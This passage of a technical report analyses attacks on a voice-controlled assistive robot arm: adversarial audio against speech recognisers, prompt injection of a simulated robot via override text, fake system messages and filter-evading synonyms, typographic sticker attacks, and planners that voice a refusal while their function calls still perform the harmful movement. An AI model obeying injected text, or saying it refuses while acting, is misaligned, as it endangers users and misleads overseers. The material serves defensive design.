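The mistakes so far are accidents. An attacker can also search for a sound that causes them, and this search is an optimisation problem. Call the recording *x*, the words in it *y*, and the recogniser *f*, so that *f(x)* is the transcript. The attacker looks for a change *d* that is too small for people to notice. To garble the command, *d* should make the transcript as wrong as possible:

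maximise error(*f(x + d)*, *y*)

To make the recogniser output a chosen sentence *t*, *d* should bring the transcript as close as possible to that sentence:

minimise error(*f(x + d)*, *t*)

A program with a copy of the model can calculate how a tiny change in each sample would shift the decoder's probabilities, and use the results to improve *d* step by step.

Garbling a command is much easier than making the system transcribe a sentence the attacker has chosen. Almost any wrong transcript will garble the command, and one wrong word may be enough. For a chosen sentence, every word has to come out as planned. If each of seven words independently had a 90% chance of doing so, all seven would be right in only about 48% of attempts.

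Playing the sound through the air makes the attack harder, because the loudspeaker, the echoes in the room and the microphone all distort the calculated pattern. The attacker also doesn't know in advance exactly how the user will speak. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack calculated from a complete recording comes too late for a live command, because the person has already finished speaking.

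An attacker without access to the model also has to do the calculation on a substitute, and the result may not work on the real one. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research which found that attacks aimed at a chosen sentence are unlikely to transfer between real-world systems. An attacker who wants the example arm to receive a particular sentence would usually find it simpler to play ordinary speech while nobody is listening, or to use one of the inaudible commands described earlier.

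Garbling attacks, however, have become more effective. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a numerical description of a recording's speech sounds, rather than adding noise to the recording, and generated a new voice recording from the result. They calculated the changes using a small version of Whisper, then tested the recordings on other recognisers. Word error rates reached about 53% on a large version of Whisper and about 40% on two recognisers with a different design. People who transcribed the recordings had a word error rate of only 5.47%.

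The researchers also played 100 English sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 7.45% for the unaltered sentences and 78.23% for the altered ones. The effect can therefore persist when the audio is played aloud in a room, but the phone faced the loudspeaker, the volume was fixed, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary.

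A bigger obstacle to using this attack on the arm is that the loudspeaker played an altered version of the whole sentence, with nobody speaking in the room. To garble the user's own command in this way, an attacker would have to replace the sound before it reached the recogniser, for example by using a program on the network.

Xie and colleagues worked on live speech instead. Their system transcribes the start of a sentence and uses a language model to predict how it will continue. Another model then produces a quiet noise to disrupt the transcription of the words that follow. The word error rate rose from about 2% to as much as 35.6%, roughly three times the rate an earlier live attack reached. In most settings, a version that used a transcript of the upcoming words did worse than the one that predicted them, so the prediction did not have to be accurate.

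These experiments ran entirely in software, with no loudspeaker or room. The noise also had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper, whose word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to compensate for damaged sound. The reliance on context that makes Whisper invent text may therefore also protect it from this noise.

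Training a recogniser on examples of attacks helps mainly against attacks of the same kind. In Liao and colleagues' tests, this training cut the word error rate under one older attack from 99.52% to about 6%. Under their own attack, the rate fell only from 75.43% to between 67% and 71%.

A heavily garbled command would probably leave the arm motionless, because the planner would have no usable instruction. At a word error rate of 78%, five or six of the seven words in the example are wrong. A single wrong word can be more dangerous, because it may produce a valid command for another object. Garbling is also dangerous when the command is "stop", because the arm may keep moving.

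### Keeping the transcript or sending the sound directly

A builder could avoid transcription errors by skipping the transcript. *Late Breaking Results* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Speech-π0.5, a vision-language-action model that accepts speech. It uses Whisper's encoder but not its decoder. A small added network compresses the encoder's 1,500 lists of numbers to 32, which go directly into the model that controls the robot.

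The main benefit of skipping the transcript is speed. On a data-centre processor, the first action came after 109.1 milliseconds, compared with 324.4 milliseconds for a system that first wrote a transcript. But the robot failed more than twice as often in both sets of simulated tasks, succeeding 89.2% and 86.0% of the time, compared with 95.6% and 95.0% for the version with text. The researchers call the text version an "oracle", which suggests that its scores assume a perfect transcript. The gap might be smaller with a real recogniser, or larger with real voices, because the speech in these tests was synthetic.

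For the example arm, saving about a fifth of a second does not justify losing the transcript. A speech detector that waits for a half-second pause already adds more delay than that. *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2024) reports an average of about 1.7 seconds between the end of a command and the start of the robot's movement. Direct speech input makes more sense for small corrections while the arm is moving, such as "left a bit", where a delay can make the gripper overshoot.

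It is also unclear whether direct input protects against adversarial audio. Without a decoder, the system can't write an invented sentence, but it still relies on Whisper's encoder, and a sound that distorts the encoder's output could make the robot act wrongly. Nan and colleagues did not test this. With a transcript, a builder can at least add checks before the planner receives the command.

### Checking the text before the planner acts

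Accepting only a small set of commands is the simplest of these checks. Davila and colleagues' surgical robot accepts seven, including "tense", "release", "pull more" and "pull less". Their program calculates the word error rate between the transcript and each command, then selects the closest command if its error rate is below a threshold. The program would reject an invented phrase such as "thank you for watching" because it is too different from every command.

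The method can fail when two commands share a word. If Whisper misses the second word and outputs only "pull", the transcript is equally close to "pull more" and "pull less", with one error in two words for each. A threshold below 50% prevents the program from guessing, but then it accepts a two-word command only if both words are correct. Commands that don't share words, such as "tighten" and "loosen", would be better.

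The example arm needs more freedom than seven fixed commands allow, but the builder can still limit which objects and destinations the system accepts. If the transcript contains "bread" and bread is not on the list, the system asks the user to repeat the command. This doesn't help if there is bread on the table, and it doesn't stop an attacker whose command uses only listed objects and destinations.

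The system built by Sangchai and colleagues sends a command to the planner only if it ends with the word "execute". This blocks most invented sentences and commands that are cut off early. Like a wake phrase, the closing word doesn't protect against someone who knows it.

The decoder's probabilities provide another check. Radford and colleagues treat a segment as silent if the probability that it contains no speech is above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1, which corresponds to about 37% per token. These thresholds are not meant to catch a single doubtful word. Suppose each word is one token, six of the seven have a probability of 0.95, and "bread" has 0.5. The average log probability is about −0.14, far above the −1 threshold. A builder should therefore also check the least certain word, especially if it names an object or a direction.

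High-confidence text can still be wrong. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that Whisper can give fluent text a high probability even when there is little or no evidence of speech. Whisper's usual thresholds may also be missing, since Zolkepli found that vLLM, a program many companies use to run large models, does not offer them.

A second speech recogniser can reveal errors even when the first reports high confidence. If the two transcripts differ in the action, the object or a negation, the arm waits and the user repeats the command. To get a chosen sentence accepted, an attacker then has to make both recognisers output it. The noise that Xie and colleagues designed for another recogniser barely affected Whisper, so the two recognisers' transcripts would probably have differed. Liao and colleagues' attack damaged the transcripts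 of both kinds of recogniser, but two badly garbled transcripts are unlikely to match.

The two recognisers should have different origins. Developers trained several newer models, including Distil-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper had written, and Zolkepli argues that these models can inherit its tendency to invent text. Users will also have to repeat themselves more often with a second recogniser. If each one transcribes 95% of commands correctly and their errors are independent, both are right about 90% of the time. A second recogniser also won't block a command from a visitor who speaks clearly, because both will transcribe it the same way.

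Reading the command back to the user can also catch that case. The arm announces, "I will put the red cup on the tray", and waits for approval. The user can then reject a misheard word, an invented sentence or a command that came from someone else, including an inaudible one. Sangchai and colleagues show the plan to the user before the arm moves, but list spoken confirmation as a future improvement.

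A light on the chosen object would be clearer than a spoken announcement, because "red cup" and "bread cup" sound almost as similar from a loudspeaker as they did from the user. The arm should also say what it is about to do, so that a user who said "don't lift the cup" hears "I will lift the cup" and knows the "don't" was missed. The arm should never treat silence as approval. A button or head switch is a safer way to approve than a spoken "yes", because an attacker who can play a command can also play a "yes".

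A user who has to approve every movement during a meal will soon approve them without listening. The builder can require approval only when a word in the transcript is uncertain, the recognisers produce different transcripts, or the movement could hurt someone.

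## Turning text into a plan

After the checks on the transcript, the planner receives the sentence "Put the red cup on the tray" and turns it into output the rest of the robot can use. The builder chooses whether that output is a function call from a fixed list, program code, or a plain-language instruction for a vision-language-action model. This choice limits the damage an attacker who controls the planner's output can do, because they can do only what the chosen form can express.

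### What each kind of output lets an attacker reach

A fixed list of functions gives the planner the least room. *ALRM* (2026), a design for arms controlled by language models, uses templates for three kinds of step: ask which objects are present, ask where they are, and pick up a named object and put it in a named place. For the example command, function calls on this pattern could be:

```
list_objects()
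get_position(object="red cup")
place(object="red cup", relation="on", destination="tray")
```

The first two calls return information, which the planner reads before it makes the next call. The first might return "red cup, blue cup, tray". If the vision program also returned words printed on the objects, the text on a card would enter the planner at this point.

*ALRM* instructs its planner to produce one action at a time and to act only on objects that are present. These instructions reduce mistakes, but the planner can still violate them, so an ordinary program has to check each action and reject any that involves a missing object.

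An attacker who controls the planner's output can choose any permitted function, change the object or destination, and repeat calls or put them in a harmful order. With six objects and four destinations, there are 24 possible placements, and an assessor can check them all. If the function accepts a position instead of a name, the attacker can choose from 72 million points in a space of 60 by 40 by 30 centimetres, at one-millimetre spacing, including some past the edge of the table or inside the user's glass.

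Sikorski and colleagues' planner returns a list of instructions with fields such as action, object and direction. A direction is harder to check than a named destination because the gripper's final position depends on where it started.

Program code for the same command can look almost identical:

```
cup = find("red cup")
tray = find("tray")
pick(cup)
place_on(tray)
```

Code is useful for requests such as "put all the cups on the tray, biggest first", which need a loop and a comparison. But a program written in a general programming language can also open files, connect to the internet or run forever. A builder can run the code in an isolated environment without access to files or a network, or reject any program that uses more than the approved functions. Rejecting such programs makes code nearly as restricted as a fixed list of commands, although loops and calculated positions are still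 hard to check before the program runs.

When a robot uses a vision-language-action model, the planner outputs a sentence that the model turns directly into movement. A program can check that sentence against a list of permitted ones, as the two systems described earlier do by sending a fixed instruction for each trained task. If the builder allows any sentence, an attacker can ask for any movement the model can produce.

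| Planner's output | What an attacker who controls it can reach | What a program can check before the arm moves |
|---|---|---|
| Function call from a fixed list | Any permitted action with any permitted object and destination | The action, the object and the destination |
| Program code | The same movements, plus whatever the robot's computer lets the code do | The functions it uses, if the builder restricts them |
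| Fixed instruction for a vision-language-action model | Any task on the list | Which task the planner chose |
| Free instruction for a vision-language-action model | Any movement the model produces for some sentence | The words, but not the movement they will cause |

For the example arm, function calls with named objects and destinations are the best choice. They can't prevent every harmful plan, so the arm also needs a plan check. For example, "put the red cup on the tray" is a valid call even if the cup is full of hot tea and somebody's hand is on the tray.

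### How a change of wording can change the movement

A free instruction can also fail without an attacker, because of how it is worded. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested how wording affects two vision-language-action models, π0 and its successor π0.5. In a simulated kitchen, π0.5 turned on a stove in every trial when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% of trials when told to "switch on the hot plate". Each figure comes from 50 arrangements of the scene.

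The researchers found this extreme pair by searching for such differences. When a language model reworded trained tasks in natural ways, π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of trials on average. But in another test on trained tasks, convoluted wording reduced success from 97% to 47%.

The failures are hard to predict. "Fire up the stove" worked in every trial, but "turn on the stove" worked in only 6%. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's success rate by up to 56 percentage points. In one task, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points. A user speaking to the arm can't control capitalisation, because the speech recogniser determines it.

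Watts and Cui reduced the problem by having a language model rewrite each instruction before the robot moved, following 10 to 20 rules learned from earlier trials. One rule kept "plate" from becoming "dish". The rewriting raised π0.5's success on trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. In tests on π0, it took about 10 to 17 seconds with large cloud models and one or two seconds with a small local one, after another 2.5 seconds of preparation. For a home arm with a few dozen tasks, it is simpler to have the planner choose from a list of sentences the builder has already tested. A rewriting model also adds another place where the instruction can change after the user has approved it.

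A vision-language-action model may also succeed without using the instruction. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 still completed the intended task in about 50% of simulated trials when given a blank instruction, evidently by picking a likely action from the scene. When the instruction described objects instead of naming them, such as calling a wine bottle a sealed container for grape-based drinks, the success rate fell to about 30%.

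A test with only a red cup and a tray on the table shows very little about instruction-following, because the model could pass by moving the only cup to the only destination. An assessor should add a blue cup and a second destination, then ask for each combination. In a security test, if an attacker changes the instruction and the arm still puts the red cup on the tray, the model may have resisted the attack, or it may not have used the instruction at all.

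In *ROBUSTVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how the wording of commands affects a physical arm. They trained π0 on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, including putting a green cup next to a green plate. The arm succeeded every time without any disturbance. They then gave it spoken commands through a speech recogniser, with dialect, unusual word order or irrelevant remarks, and ran 10 trials of each task. The failures included misreading where to put the cup and trying to place it beside the table instead of beside the plate.

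They also trained a version of the model to produce the same movement for different wordings of a request. In physical tests, this version's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. That figure combines speech with changes in lighting, camera faults and motor errors, so it does not measure resistance to odd phrasing alone. The simulated tests separate the effects more clearly:

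| Change to the instruction | Success of π0 | Success after the added training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Different words | 78.7% | 91.3% |
| Different sentence structure | 84.7% | 93.9% |
| Irrelevant, ambiguous or misspelled text | 79.2% | 80.2% |

The training helped a great deal with synonyms and sentence structure but hardly at all with irrelevant or confusing text. Irrelevant or confusing text is the closest of these to what a microphone picks up when a family is talking around the user. It is better to remove such remarks before they reach the model, and a planner that outputs function calls does this as a side effect.

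### When the planner refuses aloud and the arm still moves

Language models sometimes refuse requests that seem harmful. *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that a refusal may not stop the arm, though a builder might count on it as a safety feature. The researchers built a system much like the example arm, with a speech recogniser, a language model, a depth camera calibrated to the arm's position, and inverse kinematics, and ran it on two different six-joint arms. The attackers only had to speak to it, as any visitor could, and did not need to know which language model it used.

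The planner's answers contained a sentence for the loudspeaker and a set of function calls for the arm. For some harmful requests, the sentence was a polite refusal but the function calls still contained the requested movement. The arm acts only on the function calls, so it would have moved despite the refusal. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think this happens because safety training focuses more on conversation than on output that resembles code.

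The researchers tried three kinds of attack on the physical arms, using 35 harmful requests for each. One of the attacks exploited this mismatch. On average, the arms carried out about 69% of the requests, compared with 23% when the researchers made the requests without an attack. The planner was GPT-4-turbo, which newer models have long since replaced, so these rates are out of date.

The two-part format is still used, however. In *StretchBot* (2026), a framework for assistive robots, the planner always outputs both a machine-readable action and a sentence for the person. The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a planner that occasionally explained how to do a task but then did nothing, so the developers added a second model to tell real attempts from mere explanations.

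An ordinary program, rather than the planner, should write the spoken confirmation recommended for doubtful commands, and should build it from the function call so that the user approves what the arm will do. If the planner wrote both the confirmation and the call, the arm could announce "I will put the red cup on the tray" while the call specified another destination. The program should also discard every function call that arrives with a refusal.

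Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested a more general defence that compares the meaning of the planner's sentence with the meaning of its action. On a small open model, it reduced the success rate of the mismatch attack from 36% to 21%. But it reduced the success rate of another attack, which disguised the harm in innocent-sounding requests, only from 60% to 58%. The comparison doesn't detect a harmful movement when the planner's sentence agrees to it, because the sentence and the action match.

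Later research shows that newer models also refuse less when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same five unsafe tasks in different forms. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for written instructions, and 84% of the time when the prompt said that the model controlled a robot and asked for a written plan. The refusal rate fell to 25% when the models wrote Python code for the robot, and to 19% when they looked at camera images and commanded positions for a simulated gripper.

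Six of the models controlled a physical two-armed robot by commanding gripper positions, and they refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of its trials on the robot, although it had refused every written request.

The experiment compares separate ways of using a model, so it does not show whether today's models still refuse aloud but act anyway in the same answer. It also did not test function calls from a fixed list, though the Python test comes closest because its code used ready-made pick-and-place functions. Each task had only one wording, and another language model judged the simulated trials.

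Four of the five tasks sounded harmless. One was to put a can on a burner, and the can contained compressed air. The models went ahead with this in 174 trials and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although they named these dangers in written answers. A user of the example arm could make such a request by mistake, and the planner would be unlikely to prevent an accident by refusing.

Refusals can also depend on details that have little to do with the danger. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) reports that adding one everyday object to a scene can turn a planner's refusal into compliance, though nobody ran those plans on a robot. In *HELP* (2025), a household planner refused to move a "kitten" but made a plan once the researchers called it a "toy kitten". The planner was right to object to handling a living creature, but a user could get around the refusal by changing the description.

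An attacker can also make a request that sounds ordinary, such as moving a glass a little to the left. Nothing in the request itself would make the planner refuse it, and whether it causes harm depends on what is to the left of the glass.

### Three ways to mislead a simulated robot

An outsider can also insert text that changes the user's task. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested this on a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2. A language model turned text the robot received, such as a label on an object, into an action. In the main experiment, the genuine instruction was to drive to zone A, and the attack succeeded if the robot drove to zone B. The malicious text could arrive as printed words or as speech. In a separate test, the attacker falsified the robot's distance measurements.

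The malicious text had three versions: one openly told the robot to disregard its earlier instructions, another imitated a message from the system, and the third imitated the formatting that marks instructions inside a prompt. Dorzhiev ran each version 100 times on each of five language models. The table lists the models by size, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

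| Model | Parameters | Open override | Imitation system message | Imitation formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Vulnerability showed no trend with model size. The smallest model was as vulnerable as one with more than 17 times as many parameters, while two models of intermediate size resisted the open override completely. Dorzhiev suggests that their training may have taught them to recognise the typical words of an open override. Both models still followed the other two versions every time. The results show that a builder can't assume a larger model is safer, but they don't rule out an effect of size, because the experiment had only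 one model of each size and the models also differed in their training and developers.

The 100 runs show little about how other wordings would perform, because each version was a single fixed text. The models also ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly identical each time, although more runs can reveal variation in how a cloud service responds. The extra runs did matter for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the third version appeared to succeed every time in five runs but succeeded in only 61 of 100. Fifteen of the other 39 runs timed out, and Dorzhiev counted these as failed attacks. Excluding them, the attack success rate was about 72%.

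For the speech test, a program read the malicious texts aloud and a small version of Whisper transcribed each recording once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then received each transcript 30 times. The attack succeeded in all 30 runs with two of the transcripts and in 29 with the third, where one run timed out. The third transcript had a word error rate of 91.7%, largely because Whisper had changed the punctuation and formatting, but it kept the words that named the new destination. A malicious command can therefore still work when the word error rate is high.

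In a smaller test of printed text, Dorzhiev made five images, four of them malicious. Text-reading software recovered the text from all five, including one that was blurred. The images were computer-generated, so the test leaves out the angles, shadows and distance that affect a camera above a real table.

The remaining attack sent false distance measurements over the robot's network instead of using instructions. The robot measures distances in 360 directions, and a program summarises them in words, such as "clear" or "close", for eight sectors around the robot. This summary goes into the planner's standing instructions. In all 90 runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended. In 30 of those runs, the planner stopped because the summary described seven sectors as blocked, even though it described the way ahead as clear.

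The perfect score is unsurprising, since a robot should stop when its sensor readings indicate an obstacle. The planner had no second source to compare with the false readings. Dorzhiev acknowledges that an attacker with this much access could send motor commands directly. But false readings are harder to notice because the log records a sensible response to an obstacle. On the example arm, a false position for the tray could make the arm release the cup in mid-air, and the log would still contain a correct function call.

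### Why a filter can look better than it is

Dorzhiev also built a filter for incoming text. It first applies rules that flag suspicious words and formatting and block any message that names both zones. Another language model then checks the flagged messages that the rules did not block. The filter stopped all the known attacks without blocking any of 20 harmless commands.

The next test used 19 disguised texts, each tried 30 times on Llama-3.3-70B. In 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%), the text passed the filter and the robot drove to the wrong zone. All 58 came from two of the texts. One used synonyms missing from the filter's word list and succeeded in all 30 trials, and the other disguised the spelling and succeeded in 28.

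The filter's own failure rate was higher than 10.2%, because three more texts passed it but the planner ignored them and continued to zone A. In total, five of the 19 disguised texts got past the filter. The second language model never checked the successful attacks because the rules had classed them as harmless.

The rule about naming both zones accounted for much of the filter's effect, fully blocking three of the five categories of disguise. On an arm, such a rule would also block ordinary requests, because people often name two places, as in "Take the cup off the tray and put it on the shelf." The 20 harmless commands in the test each named only one zone, so they could not reveal this problem. A filter for the example arm would have to do without that rule, and its results could be closer to the 52.6% success rate found in an earlier evaluation with a simpler set of rules.

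### What a wheeled robot can show about an arm

The wheeled robot and the example arm share one step, in which a language model reads text and chooses an action from a list. A model that follows inserted text when choosing between two zones could also follow it when choosing between a tray and a shelf. The experiment is good evidence that this step can fail, and that it fails differently in different models.

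The simulation result is much weaker evidence of how often an arm would make a harmful movement. With two zones, an attack needs only one change to succeed, and driving to the wrong zone in a simulation injures nobody. On the arm, the new object has to be within reach, the destination has to be on the permitted list, and the gripper has to hold the object all the way.

Another difference is that the wheeled robot's task and the malicious text arrived in the same message, so the model could not use their origin to tell them apart. This resembles a transcript in which a visitor's words follow the user's. It is less like a card on the table, because the example arm receives the user's command separately from the card's text. The printed notes that Samarakoon and colleagues put under an overhead camera, described earlier, worked far less often than most of the attacks on the wheeled robot. Their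 set-up is closer to this arm, but they used different models and gave them pictures instead of plain text, so the gap has several possible causes.

### Why a warning in the prompt is not a barrier

The easiest defence is to tell the planner, in its standing instructions, to ignore commands from untrusted sources. This may well prevent some attacks, but Dorzhiev used the same standing instructions in every run with text, so the experiment does not measure how much such a warning would help.

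The warning is also only text in the prompt, and language models enforce no boundary there between instructions and data, so an attacker can imitate the warning's style or claim an exception to it. Two of the models in the experiment resisted an open override every time but followed text that merely looked official. Resisting familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

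A warning can also work when a model writes a plan but fail when it controls the robot. Sun and colleagues gave their models the same list of objects in both kinds of prompt. For the can on the burner and two other dangerous tasks, the models refused 172 of 210 requests for a written plan but did not refuse in any trial where they controlled the gripper. A builder who tests a warning in a chat window should therefore repeat the test with the planner producing real function calls.

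The warning also depends on the planner knowing which text to distrust, and a transcript does not show who spoke.

### Separating commands from observations

A builder can put the transcript of the user's command in one field and the robot's observations, such as object names, positions and printed words, in another. This makes logs easier to interpret and lets a filter treat the two differently. It also lets an ordinary program enforce rules, for example that the object and destination in a function call must both appear in the transcript. With this rule, a card that says "shelf" could not change the destination of a command that mentions only the tray.

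Putting the task instruction and the observations in separate fields does not by itself stop the planner from following malicious text. In some of their attacks, Nagaraja and colleagues left the task instruction unchanged and added the malicious text only to the list of observations. The language model received the two separately but processed both before producing a plan. The researchers regard their success rates for these attacks as an upper limit, because real text-reading software would introduce errors into the malicious text.

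A stronger arrangement withholds observations from the planner until it has chosen an action. For "Put the red cup on the tray", the planner needs only the sentence and the list of functions. It returns the names "red cup" and "tray", and the vision program then locates the objects. Text printed on a card on the table never reaches the planner, so it can't inject an instruction. However, this planner can't handle requests that depend on the scene, such as "clear away whatever is in front of me". A builder could send those requests to a second planner that receives observations but can call fewer functions, and have the user confirm its plans.

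Keeping commands and observations in separate channels does not guarantee that the contents of either can be trusted. The false distance readings contained no commands, only descriptions from a fixed vocabulary, but they still controlled where the wheeled robot went. A visitor's voice arrives in the command channel, where the planner is supposed to obey it. Even with perfect separation, the arm therefore depends on the earlier checks of who is speaking and on the vision program identifying the red cup correctly.

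## Finding the named object

The planner has returned the names "red cup" and "tray", and the vision program now has to find both objects in the overhead camera's picture. The arm can still reach for the wrong thing, because the region that best matches "red cup" may show another object.

### Matching a phrase to part of a picture

Older detectors could find only the kinds of object on a fixed list, but newer ones accept free text. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector from Meta that anyone can download. One part of the model turns the picture into lists of numbers, each describing a small area, and another part turns the text into lists of numbers. The model combines the two, proposes regions, and estimates how well each matches the text.

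A separate part estimates whether the picture contains a red cup at all. The final score for a region is the product of the two estimates:

score = P(the picture contains a red cup) × P(this region matches, if it does)

Suppose the first probability is 0.95, and the second is 0.90 for the red cup and 0.20 for a blue one. The scores are about 0.86 and 0.19, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves only the red cup. If someone takes the red cup away and the first probability falls to 0.10, no region can score more than 0.10. The program then reports that it found nothing, and the arm leaves the blue cup alone.

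The multiplication can also hide an object that is on the table. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) tried phrases such as "transparent object" in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*. Part of SAM 3 responded to many of these phrases, but a low score for the whole picture could block every detection.

An arm that always takes the best match will pick something up on every command, so it also needs a way to report that an object is absent. Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, tested absence detection with pictures from eight apartments. About 30% of their 800 queries named something that wasn't there. A language model that read captions of the pictures reported at most 9% of these objects as absent. When SAM 3 checked the most promising pictures, the best method reported 92.5% as absent, but it found only 63.8% of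 the objects that were present.

SAM 3 also missed more objects when the query contained a colour or a location, as in "blue cup". The share it found in the most promising pictures fell by 17 to 19 percentage points. *The devil is in the fine-grained details* (2023) found a similar weakness in earlier detectors, many of which struggled to reject descriptions that were wrong in a single attribute. The review *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) also found detectors more reliable at distinguishing categories than attributes. The example arm is therefore more likely to confuse a red cup with an orange one than with a tray.

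Carion and colleagues did not design SAM 3 for long descriptions or phrases that require reasoning. If the user asks for "the bowl next to the cookie box", some systems have a detector find all the bowls and a language model choose one. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes a run in which the detector found the bowls but the language model chose the one next to a small dish. The arm grasped the wrong bowl without difficulty, so the mistake would not be apparent from a log of successful grasps.

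Studies differ on how often such mistakes cause a failure. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) ran 70 trials per method on a real robot, and linking the instruction to the wrong object was the main cause of failure for every method. In the 50 real-world tasks reported in *FEIJOA* (2026), only two failures came from finding the object or from reasoning, and almost all the other failures came from the robot's physical skills. The systems and tasks differed, so neither result gives a rate for the example arm. An assessor has to measure that rate with the user's own objects, including pairs that look alike.

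### From a region to a point in space

The arm needs a position in metres, which the program calculates from the region and the depth reading. In a new example, the camera is 0.60 metres above the table, and the middle of the cup's region is at column 410, row 285. The rim is 0.50 metres below the camera.

The calculation also uses two properties of the camera. Its image centre, the pixel straight ahead of the lens, is at column 320, row 240. Its focal length is 600 pixels, which means that an object 1 metre wide at a distance of 1 metre would span 600 pixels. The cup's position relative to the camera is then:

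```
x = (410 − 320) × 0.50 / 600 = 0.075 m
y = (285 − 240) × 0.50 / 600 = 0.0375 m
z = 0.50 m
```

The robot measures positions from its base, with x pointing forwards, y to the left and z up. In these coordinates, the camera is at (0.30, 0, 0.60). It looks straight down, with the columns of the picture running forwards, so the program reverses y and z:

```
x = 0.30 + 0.075  =  0.375 m
y = 0    − 0.0375 = −0.0375 m
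z = 0.60 − 0.50   =  0.10 m
```

The rim is 37.5 centimetres ahead of the base, 3.75 centimetres to the right and 10 centimetres above the table. Inverse kinematics turns this point into joint angles.

Calibration means measuring where the camera is and which way it points. If the camera is tilted 2° from the direction the program assumes, the target moves sideways by about:

0.50 m × tan(2°) = 0.0175 m, or 1.75 cm

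If the cup is 8 centimetres wide and the gripper opens to 10, there is only 1 centimetre of clearance on each side, so one finger comes down on the rim. Other errors have different effects on the same target:

| Error | Effect on the target |
|---|---|
| Camera tilted by 2° | About 1.75 cm to one side |
| Camera twisted by 2° around its line of sight | About 0.3 cm to one side |
| Camera shifted by 1 cm | 1 cm to one side |
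| Depth read from the table beside the cup instead of the rim | 10 cm too low and about 1.7 cm to one side |

The last error is easy to make because an overhead camera sees into the cup. Many pixels in the region may belong to the bottom of the cup, so an average depth gives a point below the rim. For a cup, the program can instead discard stray readings and use the smallest remaining depths in the region.

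Glass and polished metal cause a different problem, because the depth readings can be wrong. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) reports that the robot got the wrong heights for a glass plate and a polished stove. It had the right plan but ran out of time trying to line up with the target. *GuidedVLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that closed the gripper on empty space beside the target. This error was worse with transparent laboratory glassware. Replacing the coordinate calculation with a single model therefore does not remove the problem.

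An accidental bump or a visitor deliberately turning the camera can spoil the calibration. The program can detect this using a printed marker glued to the table. Before each command, it calculates the marker's position and does not move the arm if the result is more than a few millimetres from the recorded position. A 2° tilt would shift the calculated position by about 2 centimetres, well above this limit.

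### A printed word that passes for the object

In a typographic attack, a label with an object's name on it makes the vision program match that name to the wrong thing. For example, a sticker that reads "red cup" could make a blue cup match the user's request. This can work even if no text from the picture reaches the planner, because the sticker doesn't give an instruction, unlike the printed notes that redirect a planner.

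The attack is best known from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a phrase into another, then scores how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The picture's list reflects everything in the picture, including writing, so a blue cup with "red cup" written on it can score highly for the phrase "red cup". *QuISE* (2026) traces the attack to a 2021 study in which misleading labels overrode what a picture showed.

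In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested whether such a mistake would affect which object a robot grasped. They used a simulated household robot that searches for an object, picks it up and takes it to another piece of furniture. One model outlined the objects in view, and CLIP scored how well each outlined area matched the name of the requested object. If the highest score was above 0.28, the program recorded that area as the requested object in a stored map of the home.

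Each attack used one sticker bearing the object's name, placed along the robot's expected route so that the robot would come across it before the real object. The sticker's appearance was not adjusted to make it more effective.

The robot was poorly suited to the test because it usually failed even without an attack. Of 1,199 trial tasks, it completed 10 and failed only at the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu used only these 59 tasks because in the others they could not have told whether the sticker caused the failure.

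With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 tasks, an attack success rate of 67.8%. It delivered that object in 7 of the 40. In the other 33, it carried the object to the destination but failed to put it down, as also happened without the sticker. In the remaining 19 tasks, the sticker had no effect because the robot never saw it clearly enough for the score to pass 0.28.

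The mistake persisted because the program stored it in the map and never compared the entry with a new picture. In several runs, the robot recorded the sticker as the object, explored the home for several seconds, and then came back to pick the sticker up.

These results show that a misread label can lead to a wrong grasp, but the 67.8% figure is a weak guide to the risk for a real arm. The researchers added the CLIP stage themselves, and they say the robot's standard detector is not vulnerable to printed words. In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the simulated robot picked up the sticker itself. The simulator counts a grasp as successful if the gripper is close enough, but a real gripper would struggle to lift a sticker from a table. In the other three attacks, the robot picked up a knife that was in front of the sticker.

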